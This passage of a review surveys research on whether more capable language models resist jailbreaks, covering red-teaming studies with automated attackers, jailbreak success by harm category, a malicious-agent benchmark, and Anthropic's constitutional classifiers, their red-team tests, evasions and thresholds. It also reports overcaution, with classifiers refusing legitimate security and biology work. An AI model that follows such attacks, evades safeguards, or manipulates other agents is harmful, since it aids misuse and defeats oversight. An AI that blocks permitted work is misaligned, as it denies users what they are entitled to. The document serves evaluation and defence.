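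Gray Swan planned to repeat the later competition every quarter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new open-weight model, includes results from its prompt-injection arena and from another public challenge. Nobody seems to have published a new correlation with capability from these rounds.

Gray Swan's hazard tracker may offer a better opportunity. Adding capability scores for its 54 models would allow separate correlations for chemical and biological safeguards. If the 54 models were independent, a correlation of 0.31 would have a p-value of about 0.02 and an interval of 0.05 to 0.53, which excludes zero. The real uncertainty would be larger because the models come from far fewer than 54 companies, but the result would at least concern the harms people have in mind when they cite the 2025 figure.

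## Studies that find a link between capability and resistance

In the 2025 competition, people attacked a fairly narrow range of strong models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as attackers instead, so they could measure the capability of both attacker and target. They found a much stronger link between capability and resistance. Attacks usually failed when the target was far more capable than the attacker, and the success rate depended on the size of that gap.

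### Success and the capability gap

The researchers tested 22 attacker models against 29 target models, in more than 600 pairs. All the attackers were open-weight models, and the researchers had removed their safety training so that the models would carry out the attacks. The targets were the original versions of those models plus seven closed ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

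Capability is measured by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects including physics, law and psychology. The attackers used up to four published methods that imitate how people persuade a model to break its rules. Each pair worked through 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The researchers kept the result of whichever method did best.

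An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The highest success rate that any attacker reached against a target fell slowly as the target's score rose, then steeply once the target outscored the strongest attacker, which scored about 62%. The R² of this fit was 0.83, compared with 0.097 in the competition, although the researchers left out four models that didn't follow the trend.

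To put both sides into one formula, Panfilov and colleagues convert every percentage p to log-odds,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

so that a step near 0 or 100% counts for more than the same step near 50%. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

and the median curve across the targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Suppose an attacker that scores 60% faces a target that scores 80%. Their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. The formula gives 1.73 × (−0.98) − 0.79 = −2.49, which converts back to a success rate of about 8%. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs.

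| Attacker's score | Target at 40% | Target at 60% | Target at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 31% | 8% |
| 80% | 91% | 71% | 31% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | 87% |

An attacker exactly as capable as its target breaks 31% of the requests, at any capability level. To break half of them, it must be more capable than the target, for instance scoring 70% against a target that scores 60%. The figures for attackers at 80% and 95% are extrapolations, because no attacker scored that high.

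### Capability or safety training

The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, using all the attackers. A target's own score is the same at every point on its line, so the slope of 1.73 shows how much a better attacker gains, but not directly how much a better target does.

Comparing the lines suggests that a target's capability matters. Plotted against the gap, the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna families followed similar curves. If a target's capability made no difference, an attacker at 60% would do equally well against targets at 60% and 80%, and the lines would be spread far apart. The Qwen2.5 curve also came close to the results for the OpenAI and Google reasoning models, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

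That is good evidence that more capable models are harder for a given attacker to break, but weaker evidence that capability is the reason. The most capable targets were also among the newest, and their developers may have done more safety training. Panfilov and colleagues define a target's defensive capability as the extent of its safety tuning, and they use MMLU-Pro as a stand-in because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use for safety. The trend within the Qwen2.5 family is more persuasive because its models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and presumably had similar safety training.

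The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, which were left out of the fit, show how much training can matter. Llama 2 13B scores only about 26% on MMLU-Pro, yet it held up well against attackers with more than twice its score. The researchers suspect that particular choices in safety training explain this. Llama 2 is known for refusing harmless requests too, and Meta seems to have trained Llama 3 8B on examples of attacks. Later Llama models are more capable but lack this unusual resistance and follow the general trend.

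The researchers also tried one of their methods on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguous requests about catastrophic risks. Every attacker did better there than on HarmBench, and the relation with capability had the same shape. So the most severe requests weren't the best protected in this test. Most of the targets were open-weight models, which don't have the biology filters that companies add to their own systems. Neither set of results separates biology from cyber or fraud.

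### Attackers improve too

The curve describes resistance relative to a particular attacker, so a model's predicted resistance can fall when a stronger attacker appears. For a deployed model that scores 80%, the formula predicts that attacks will succeed on 8% of requests when the best available attacker scores 60%. If somebody releases an open-weight model that also scores 80%, the prediction rises to 31%, even though the deployed model hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. If attackers and targets improve at the same pace, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the success rate.

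Attack success rates also differ less between targets when the attacker is very strong. Raising the target's score from 40% to 80% cuts the success rate from 65% to 8% if the attacker scores 60%, but only from 99% to 87% if the attacker scores 95%. A test with very strong attackers and many attempts could therefore find a weak link between capability and resistance even if the formula were exactly right.

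The researchers use their curve to forecast how well human red-teamers will do, assuming that a human is equivalent to an attacker scoring 89.8%. Such a person would succeed on about 64% of requests against a target scoring 80%, but only 11% against a target scoring 95%. People would therefore lose their advantage once models had clearly overtaken them.

AISI's success against GPT-5.6 shows that expert red-teaming can still work. Its experts had privileged access and weren't limited to 25 attempts, so this doesn't refute the curve, but it suggests that an exam score is a poor measure of how well an expert attacks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a person who discovers a trick on one request can use it on the next, while their automated attackers started afresh each time. They also found that an attacker's success was more closely correlated with its scores in subjects such as psychology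 than in science and engineering, perhaps because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

The attack method also matters. The best of the four methods still worked at gaps where the others mostly failed, so a new method could raise success rates against every model even if the attackers' general capability stayed the same.

### Size and attack success in five harm categories

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) also found a strong trend, this time with separate results for different harms. Pal, an independent researcher, tested 12 models on 400 requests, 80 in each of five categories: cybercrime, fraud, misinformation, harassment, and material related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each model received every request twice, once in plain form and once inside a published jailbreak.

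The jailbreaks' success rate in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion. Across the ten models whose size is public, Pal's figures give a correlation of about −0.87 between attack success and the logarithm of size (R² of about 0.75).

The table shows the jailbreak success rate, in percent, for six of the models.

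| Model | Parameters | All categories | Cybercrime | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 70.8 | 88.3 | 54.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 25.4 | 30.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 51.2 | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 17.4 | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 9.4 | 9.2 | 8.1 |

Larger models resisted better in both categories, but the improvement was proportionally smaller for cybercrime. The smallest Qwen model failed 1.6 times as often on cybercrime as on CBRN, and DeepSeek-V3 failed 2.3 times as often. The gap in percentage points still shrank because both rates fell. With 80 requests per category, chance could explain the gap for DeepSeek-V3, but not for either Qwen model.

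In 10 of the 12 models, the rates for cybercrime and fraud were both higher than those for misinformation and CBRN. Fraud was the weakest category for Qwen2.5-7B, at 76%. Pal suggests that safety training may cover CBRN and misinformation more thoroughly. Some requests may also look more harmful than others. The categories are rough, since Pal sorted some requests by keyword.

The overall effect of size is probably somewhat smaller than Pal's results suggest. Pal ran compressed versions of the models below 8 billion parameters on a free online service, and reached the larger models through their providers or a gateway. The larger models may therefore have had filters that the small ones lacked. The automated judge was also less reliable for the models that failed most often. But when Pal subtracted every incoherent reply from the success rates, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still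 averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones.

Size predicted the results of some individual models poorly. Phi-3.5-mini failed half as often as Qwen2.5-7B, which is almost twice its size. Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with 47 billion parameters, failed 41% of the time. The trend also flattened among the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had nearly the same success rate, although DeepSeek-V3 has nine times as many parameters, only some of which it uses at once.

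Pal also sent requests to four models through five cities, including Tokyo and Berlin, and detected no effect of location. The test could have missed a shift of several points in a single city. Requests to three of the models went through a gateway that may have hidden the city from the company running the model.

### No link, or the opposite one

*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reported no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks. The benchmark comes from Giskard, a company that sells AI security testing. It covers English, French and Spanish and uses only well-known jailbreaks. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of them, while every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted less than half, and some as little as 27%.

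Larger models and reasoning models, however, were significantly better at resisting plain harmful requests. Reasoning models were also better at resisting jailbreaks that put a harmful request in a legitimate-looking context. This is what one would expect if capability helps a model recognise harm but doesn't protect it against every kind of disguise. The evidence on encoded requests is unclear, because Berenstein reports in one place that less capable models resisted them better and in another that more capable models were safer.

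Size also isn't the same as capability, since a small recent model can outperform a large old one. A study could therefore find no link between size and resistance even if capability affected resistance. Berenstein also reports no coefficient, so readers can't tell whether the correlation was near zero or was moderate and the test was too small to detect it.

By contrast, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) found that AI agents' harmful behaviour increased with the quality of their work. The study simulated five settings in which several agents work together. One agent was secretly malicious and tried to make the others carry out one of 238 harmful actions. It succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 76% with GPT-4.1. With Llama, the rate rose from 68% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 82%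 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The malicious agent always ran on the same model as its victims, so the capability gap was zero. Panfilov and colleagues' formula would therefore predict the same success rate at every capability level rather than a rise.

A stronger attacker explains at most part of the increase. When a fixed text in the user's instructions replaced the malicious agent, success still rose from 52% for the smaller Llama model to 64% for the larger. When similar text was in a tool's output instead, success rose only from 28% to 31%. A likely reason for the rest of the increase is that the larger model is more competent at carrying out the harmful actions.

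Even here, the trend had a large exception. The reasoning model Qwen3 had the lowest overall rate of the eight models, at 40%, but its rate ranged from 13% when agents debated the answer to a question to 95% when they planned a trip, the highest of any model in that setting. Reasoning seems to have helped it a lot against bad arguments but hardly at all against harmful bookings and messages.

Competence and resistance can pull in opposite directions within one measure. Panfilov and colleagues cite work by Huang, Li and Tang that found both effects, with highly capable models refusing more consistently and weak ones often failing to produce anything harmful. In simplified form,

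chance of harm = chance that the model complies × chance that it can do the task.

Suppose that a weak, a medium and a strong model comply with harmful requests 80%, 60% and 20% of the time, and can do the task 30%, 80% and 95% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives chances of harm of 24%, 48% and 19%. Although compliance falls at every step, the correlation between capability and harm is only −0.16 if the models are evenly spaced in capability. A straight line fits these data poorly because harm rises and then falls. A study that tested only the weak and medium models would find that harm increases with capability.

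### Earlier work on scale

Howe (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, notes that Ganguli and colleagues had already linked model size to resistance against human red-teamers in 2022, but had tested only three sizes.

*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a FAR.AI project, studied the effect of model size more systematically. It used simple tasks with a clear right answer, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and counted an attack as successful if added text made the model answer wrongly. It did not include harm categories. All the models came from one family with the same architecture and training data, which removes the differences between companies that complicate the later studies.

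FAR.AI's post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale* reports that, without any defence, larger models were slightly more robust, but the relation was noisy. Random differences in training could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold.

The trend became much clearer after adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacks that worked. Larger models needed fewer examples and ended up more robust. Training against a weak attack also helped large models, but not small ones, resist a stronger, unfamiliar attack. In these experiments, size did little by itself but made safety training more effective. If the same is true of chatbots, capability and developer effort are compatible explanations, because a more capable model benefits more from the same effort.

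Adversarial training also takes proportionally more computing for larger models. In the 2025 follow-up, Howe and his co-authors found that attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders gained from adversarial training, for every model they studied. They thought larger models might eventually reverse the attackers' advantage.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. It combined many capability benchmarks into one component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, and correlated each safety benchmark with that component. According to Panfilov and colleagues, it was the first study to quantify the relation between capability and jailbreak success, and it found that human-like jailbreaks succeeded less often on more capable models.

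If a safety score correlates strongly with capability, a better score doesn't show that the developer did any additional safety work. The paper's title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

Later work hasn't settled the cause. Pal cites a 2026 review by Xu, Hu and colleagues that found newer frontier models far more resistant than older ones and linked this to newer safety training and red-teaming. HarmBench had found that size had no effect on resistance within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a set of models derived from DeepSeek, one automated attack worked better on larger models, succeeding about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion.

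### Why the results differ

| Study | Capability measure | Attack | Harm categories | Did more capable models resist better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | Other models, mostly weaker than the best targets | Pooled | Yes, strongly |
| Pal | Size | Fixed, published jailbreaks | Five, also reported separately | Yes, strongly |
| Howe and colleagues (2024) | Size | Automatically chosen text | None | Slightly; clearly after adversarial training |
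| Ren and colleagues (2024) | Component from many benchmarks | Human-like jailbreaks | Pooled | Yes |
| 2025 agent competition | GPQA | Recorded human attacks | Four, pooled | Slightly |
| Berenstein | Size | Well-known jailbreaks | Pooled | No link found |
| Nöther and colleagues | Quality of agents' work | A malicious agent running the same model | 17 kinds of agent harm | No, they did worse |

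Differences in the range of models tested probably explain much of the disagreement. The two studies with the strongest links included models of a billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than any in the 2025 competition. Llama 3.2 1B scores about 17% on MMLU-Pro, while Llama 3.3 70B, at the lower end of the competition's range, scores about 60%. The competition's models may therefore have covered only a third of the spread in scores in the capability-gap study.

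The effect of a narrower range is easy to estimate. If a straight-line relation has a certain R² over the full range, and a study covers a fraction u of the spread, the expected value is

narrow R² = R² × u² / (1 − R² + R² × u²).

With an R² of 0.83 and u = 1/3, the expected R² is 0.35. That is far below 0.83 and consistent with the competition's data, which are compatible with values up to about 0.45. But the competition's models would have to cover only about a seventh of the spread for the expected value to fall to 0.097. A narrow range could account for much of the difference, but probably not all of it.

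Differences between the attackers explain some of the remaining difference between the results. Panfilov and colleagues used attackers that were weaker than the best targets, which is the range where their curve shows capability having the most effect. The competition's human attackers could share ideas and try again. The capability-gap study is the closer match for concerns about amateurs with an old open-weight model, while the competition better matches concerns about skilled and patient attackers.

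How a study defines a successful attack can reverse the direction of the link between capability and resistance. In the study of agents, for example, an attack succeeded only if the model caused harm, which took skill. Tests that only require the model to write a harmful answer take less skill, though very weak models can fail at those too.

Differences between developers add variation that none of the studies of finished chatbots fully removes. The gap between Anthropic's and Google's models in Berenstein's test is large enough to hide a moderate effect of model size. Comparisons within one model family avoid most of this problem and tend to show a link between capability and resistance, although HarmBench's null result and the DeepSeek-derived models are exceptions.

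Differences between harm categories can't explain much of the disagreement, because most of the studies pooled the categories. For ordinary misuse by a chatbot's user, only Pal compares the effect of model size across categories, and those comparisons use about 80 requests per category for each model.

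## Classifiers built for chosen domains at Anthropic

Most of the studies of capability and resistance compared models that also differed in their safeguards, which makes the results hard to interpret. Anthropic has run tests that keep the model the same and change only the safeguards. It builds classifiers for particular harm categories and places them around a finished model, so any gain in robustness can't come from the model's general capability.

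### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a list of rules in ordinary language, called a constitution. The rules name the kinds of content the classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked kinds include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed kinds include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The researchers consider the allowed list essential for limiting over-refusal, presumably because a classifier trained only on weapons questions would learn to block anything that mentions a chemical.

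A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers that fit each rule. The researchers use software to translate and rephrase these examples and to combine some with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier is trained on the same content in many forms. They also use a model to generate new attacks and add ordinary harmless requests.

Finally, they train two classifiers on the labelled examples. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each word or part of a word, how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

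To cover a new domain, the developer writes new rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, without changing the main model. A domain that nobody has written rules for gets no classifier, however capable the main model is.

### Tests of the first classifiers

Anthropic first tested a prototype on questions about CBRN weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the system, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the system answering all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

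The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, so no company could sell it as a product. The test showed only that strong protection was possible if the system also refused a large share of ordinary requests.

The researchers then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against the same model with different layers of protection:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate (%) |
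|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Refusal training | 14 |
| Refusal training and request classifier | 2 |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5 |

Refusal training blocked about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model. The classifiers blocked nearly all of the rest. Even the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the safeguards that many no longer asked for anything harmful.

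To make a version that customers could use, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested it with thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, unlike those in the training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the table because the researchers had first discarded every attempt that failed on a model without safety training.

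The success rate fell at least 17-fold with no change in general capability. Computing rose by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. However, these attacks were written in advance, and nobody had yet tried to break this version in particular.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results from a later public challenge to break classifiers trained to block chemical weapons questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average and at least 33. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it went on to deploy may be easier to break, because they were smaller and had to refuse fewer legitimate requests.

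Capability did help classifiers catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes, and the larger ones were consistently better at it. A developer with better models can therefore build better classifiers, but it still has to choose which domain to cover and pay for the extra computing.

### What changed in the 2026 version

In the first design, the classifier that checked answers did not receive the requests, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single classifier that reads both together. It let fewer attacks through but took 50% more compute to run.

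To reduce compute, Anthropic split the screening into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. Because the first stage doesn't block anything itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe of the main model's internal activity. It adds almost no computation because the main model has already done most of the work. In an example with Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd score wouldn't cause a harmless answer to be marked as harmful. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, where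 the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack produced answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Version | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
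|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Single classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The clearest result is the reduction in added compute. If the first design added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported for theirs, the final version would add less than 1%.

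The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt was little more than a quarter of the first design's. But if the two systems were equally strong, attackers would still find one vulnerability or none in the final version about 15% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between versions, and the systems protected different Claude models.

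The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger than it does in the table. In the table, the first design's rate is already only 0.073%, and the two intermediate versions have lower rates than the final one.

### Which domains Anthropic covered, and when

Until May 2025, Anthropic relied mainly on refusal training to stop its models from helping with CBRN weapons. It added classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4, as part of stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's policy requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company hadn't established that Opus 4 was this capable but couldn't rule it out. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less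 on the relevant tests and wasn't close to the capability level that requires the protections.

The announcement described the new measures as protection against CBRN weapons in general, but according to a footnote in the full report, the classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons". Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to some of the other three categories.

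At launch, the new classifiers didn't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or any other harm. For those, Opus 4 relied on refusal training and Anthropic's existing general misuse detection. Coverage like this could produce a gap like the one AISI found between five hours for biology and ten minutes for other harms, although AISI hasn't named the model.

Even within biology, the classifiers targeted a narrow range of content. In Anthropic's tests before release, they blocked everything from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, but only 72.3% of a virology test and 64.6% of a broader set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Anthropic hadn't expected them to block every question in the last two, because the creators of those tests had excluded the most dangerous questions.

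The list of domains was much longer a year later:

| Date | Model | Domains with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Biological weapons |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CBRN weapons (test on real traffic) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber, biology, chemistry, distillation, some AI development |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | The same, with narrower rules for biology |

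Distillation means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. The AI development category covers a few specialised tasks, such as building the infrastructure to train large models.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected users with some of the safeguards lifted. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 usually passes it to a weaker model. At launch, flagged cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September 2026, flagged biology and chemistry requests went to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8. In effect, Anthropic lowers the system's capability only in a few domains.

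Anthropic's cyber classifier is especially broad. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it blocks most steps of an attack, including early exploration of a target's network. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign), each with its own response. Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new cyber classifier, which it says flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

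Anthropic first launched the AI development safeguard without telling users when it was active. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards can be narrower and raise very few false alarms because attackers can't probe them. Anthropic called the decision to hide it "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the safeguard visible.

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have classifiers, but for a narrower set of high-risk requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company set the safeguards in line with the models' gains in capability. As at OpenAI, more capable models get stronger safeguards because company policy requires them in specified domains.

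Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, doesn't list fraud, harassment or child exploitation among the domains with special classifiers, so these apparently still depend on refusal training and general monitoring. The list may be incomplete, because Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in explosives, another unlisted domain, although refusal training alone could explain that. Even so, Anthropic lists a classifier against copying its model but none against fraud, so its choice of domains reflects the company's priorities as well as what its models can do.

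### The threshold and its price

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks the exchange. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. Developers can change the threshold at any time without retraining.

To choose their thresholds, Sharma and colleagues first limited how much the classifiers could disrupt ordinary use. On one set of real conversations, for example, the classifiers could increase the refusal rate for harmless exchanges by at most half a percentage point. Among the threshold settings that met all such limits, they picked the one that caught the most jailbreaks.

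For Fable 5, Anthropic gave more weight to catching attacks. Anthropic says it used a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models, meaning that it blocks more harmless or low-risk requests as a precaution. So a more capable model can be less useful than its predecessor for legitimate work close to a guarded domain.

The price of a strict threshold depends on how many legitimate requests resemble harmful ones:

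legitimate requests blocked = legitimate look-alikes × error rate.

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. In a domain with 2,000 such requests a day, it blocks 200 of them, and in a domain with 50,000, it blocks 5,000. To reduce that to 200 in the larger domain, the developer would have to cut the error rate to 0.4%.

With the same classifier, the only way to do that is to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through. Suppose the scores of harmful requests and of legitimate look-alikes each follow a bell curve, with averages three standard deviations apart.

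| Error rate on look-alikes | Legitimate requests blocked, small domain | Legitimate requests blocked, large domain | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 5,000 | 96% |
| 0.4% | 8 | 200 | 64% |

A developer who accepts 200 wrongly blocked requests a day in each domain would catch 96% of the harmful requests in the small domain and 64% in the large one. The classifier is equally good in both, and the large domain is less safe only because more people make legitimate requests there.

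This is the main reason tight safeguards are less disruptive in biology than in cyber, where programmers look for flaws in code all day. The figures in the example are invented because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of legitimate requests in either domain, but the company's decisions fit the pattern. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people outside biology could start using it. Blocking almost all programming queries would have removed one of the model's main uses.

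Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that false alarms are more common in cyber. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, customers pay for requests that the biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before the model answers. Anthropic says these categories have its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories, including cyber.

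The advantage of biology depends on how broad the developer's rules are, though. Few harmless requests resemble prohibited ones if the rules cover only methods for making a pathogen more dangerous, but rules that cover biology in general also catch patients' questions about blood tests, and the domain is no longer small.

A low overall refusal rate can hide a high refusal rate for a few users. If a service handles a million requests a day and blocks 200 of the 2,000 in a small domain, those 200 are only 0.02% of the total, less than the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their final system. But people who work in that domain have one request in ten blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' effect on refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole.

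### Objections and Anthropic's replies

Researchers object most that the safeguards block legitimate work. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. A security practitioner told SecurityBrief US that legitimate prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than the roughly 5% Anthropic had reported. Both accounts could be right if the 5% is an average over many kinds of user, because the rate for people who work on security all day would be much higher.

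Anthropic concedes that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, but argues that biological misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Wrongly blocked users normally get an answer from an Opus model instead, though customers who build on the model through the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to people with health or educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It offers verified scientists looser safeguards on some other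 models and plans to extend such access.

The 85% measures only how much less the classifier blocks. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but its post gives no catch rate for before or after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became better at distinguishing such research from benign requests or just more lenient.

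Attackers can also find new ways past a classifier. Expert red-teamers outside Anthropic's reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic relies on finding successful attacks on its classifiers and fixing the weaknesses quickly, and has never claimed that the classifiers are unbreakable. In one test, the company generated variations on attacks from the first half of an earlier red-teaming exercise and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, although deploying a new classifier can take days.

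Repairs can increase over-refusal. In the same test, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of ordinary biology exam questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this.

When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak for biological weapons would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The company has published no count of such days to check the forecast against. Losing access on the other days would seriously hinder a project that needs help for months, but it would matter much less to someone who needs help for a single afternoon and can wait until a jailbreak is available.

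The same difference between long and short projects limits what the classifiers can do for other harms. Based on their most successful red-teamer, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If every step needs a detailed answer and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps is

0.6^n.

The chance of getting every step past the classifier is about 0.6% for ten steps, 36% for two and 60% for one. A classifier that often misses harmful requests can therefore protect well against a long weapons project but poorly against a crime that needs only one or two answers.

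Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 safeguards report that protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, and against routes to CBRN weapons other than those it had focused on. It considers these threats less likely but says it is uncertain. When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic also said that the new measures weren't meant to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons.

That reply makes sense for a policy about catastrophes, but it does little for victims of ordinary crime. A single answer may be enough to produce a convincing scam message, so a fraud classifier that missed even a small share of requests would still let criminals get usable material. Legitimate requests for persuasive emails are also probably far more numerous than legitimate questions about pathogens, so the classifier would be tolerable only if it wrongly blocked a very small share of them.

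## One model under different guardrails for different users

In its classifier experiments, Anthropic kept a model fixed and changed the safeguards around it. Since June 2026, it has also released the same model with different safeguards as two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. OpenAI likewise varies how much GPT-6 Astra helps depending on who the user is. If general capability alone determined how hard a model is to misuse, every version of the same model would be equally hard to misuse.

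### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable is on general release, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations and has looser safeguards in the life sciences and cybersecurity.

Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups, which differ in how much Fable's classifiers block. The classifiers should block everything in the prohibited group, such as ransomware and other malware. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, which includes penetration testing (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Security professionals do this work every day, and Anthropic explains that only context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission, separates legitimate cases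 from harmful ones. It plans to keep blocking such work on Fable until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. The classifiers allow many low-risk requests, though the safety margin still blocks a large fraction of them, and they should allow debugging and patching.

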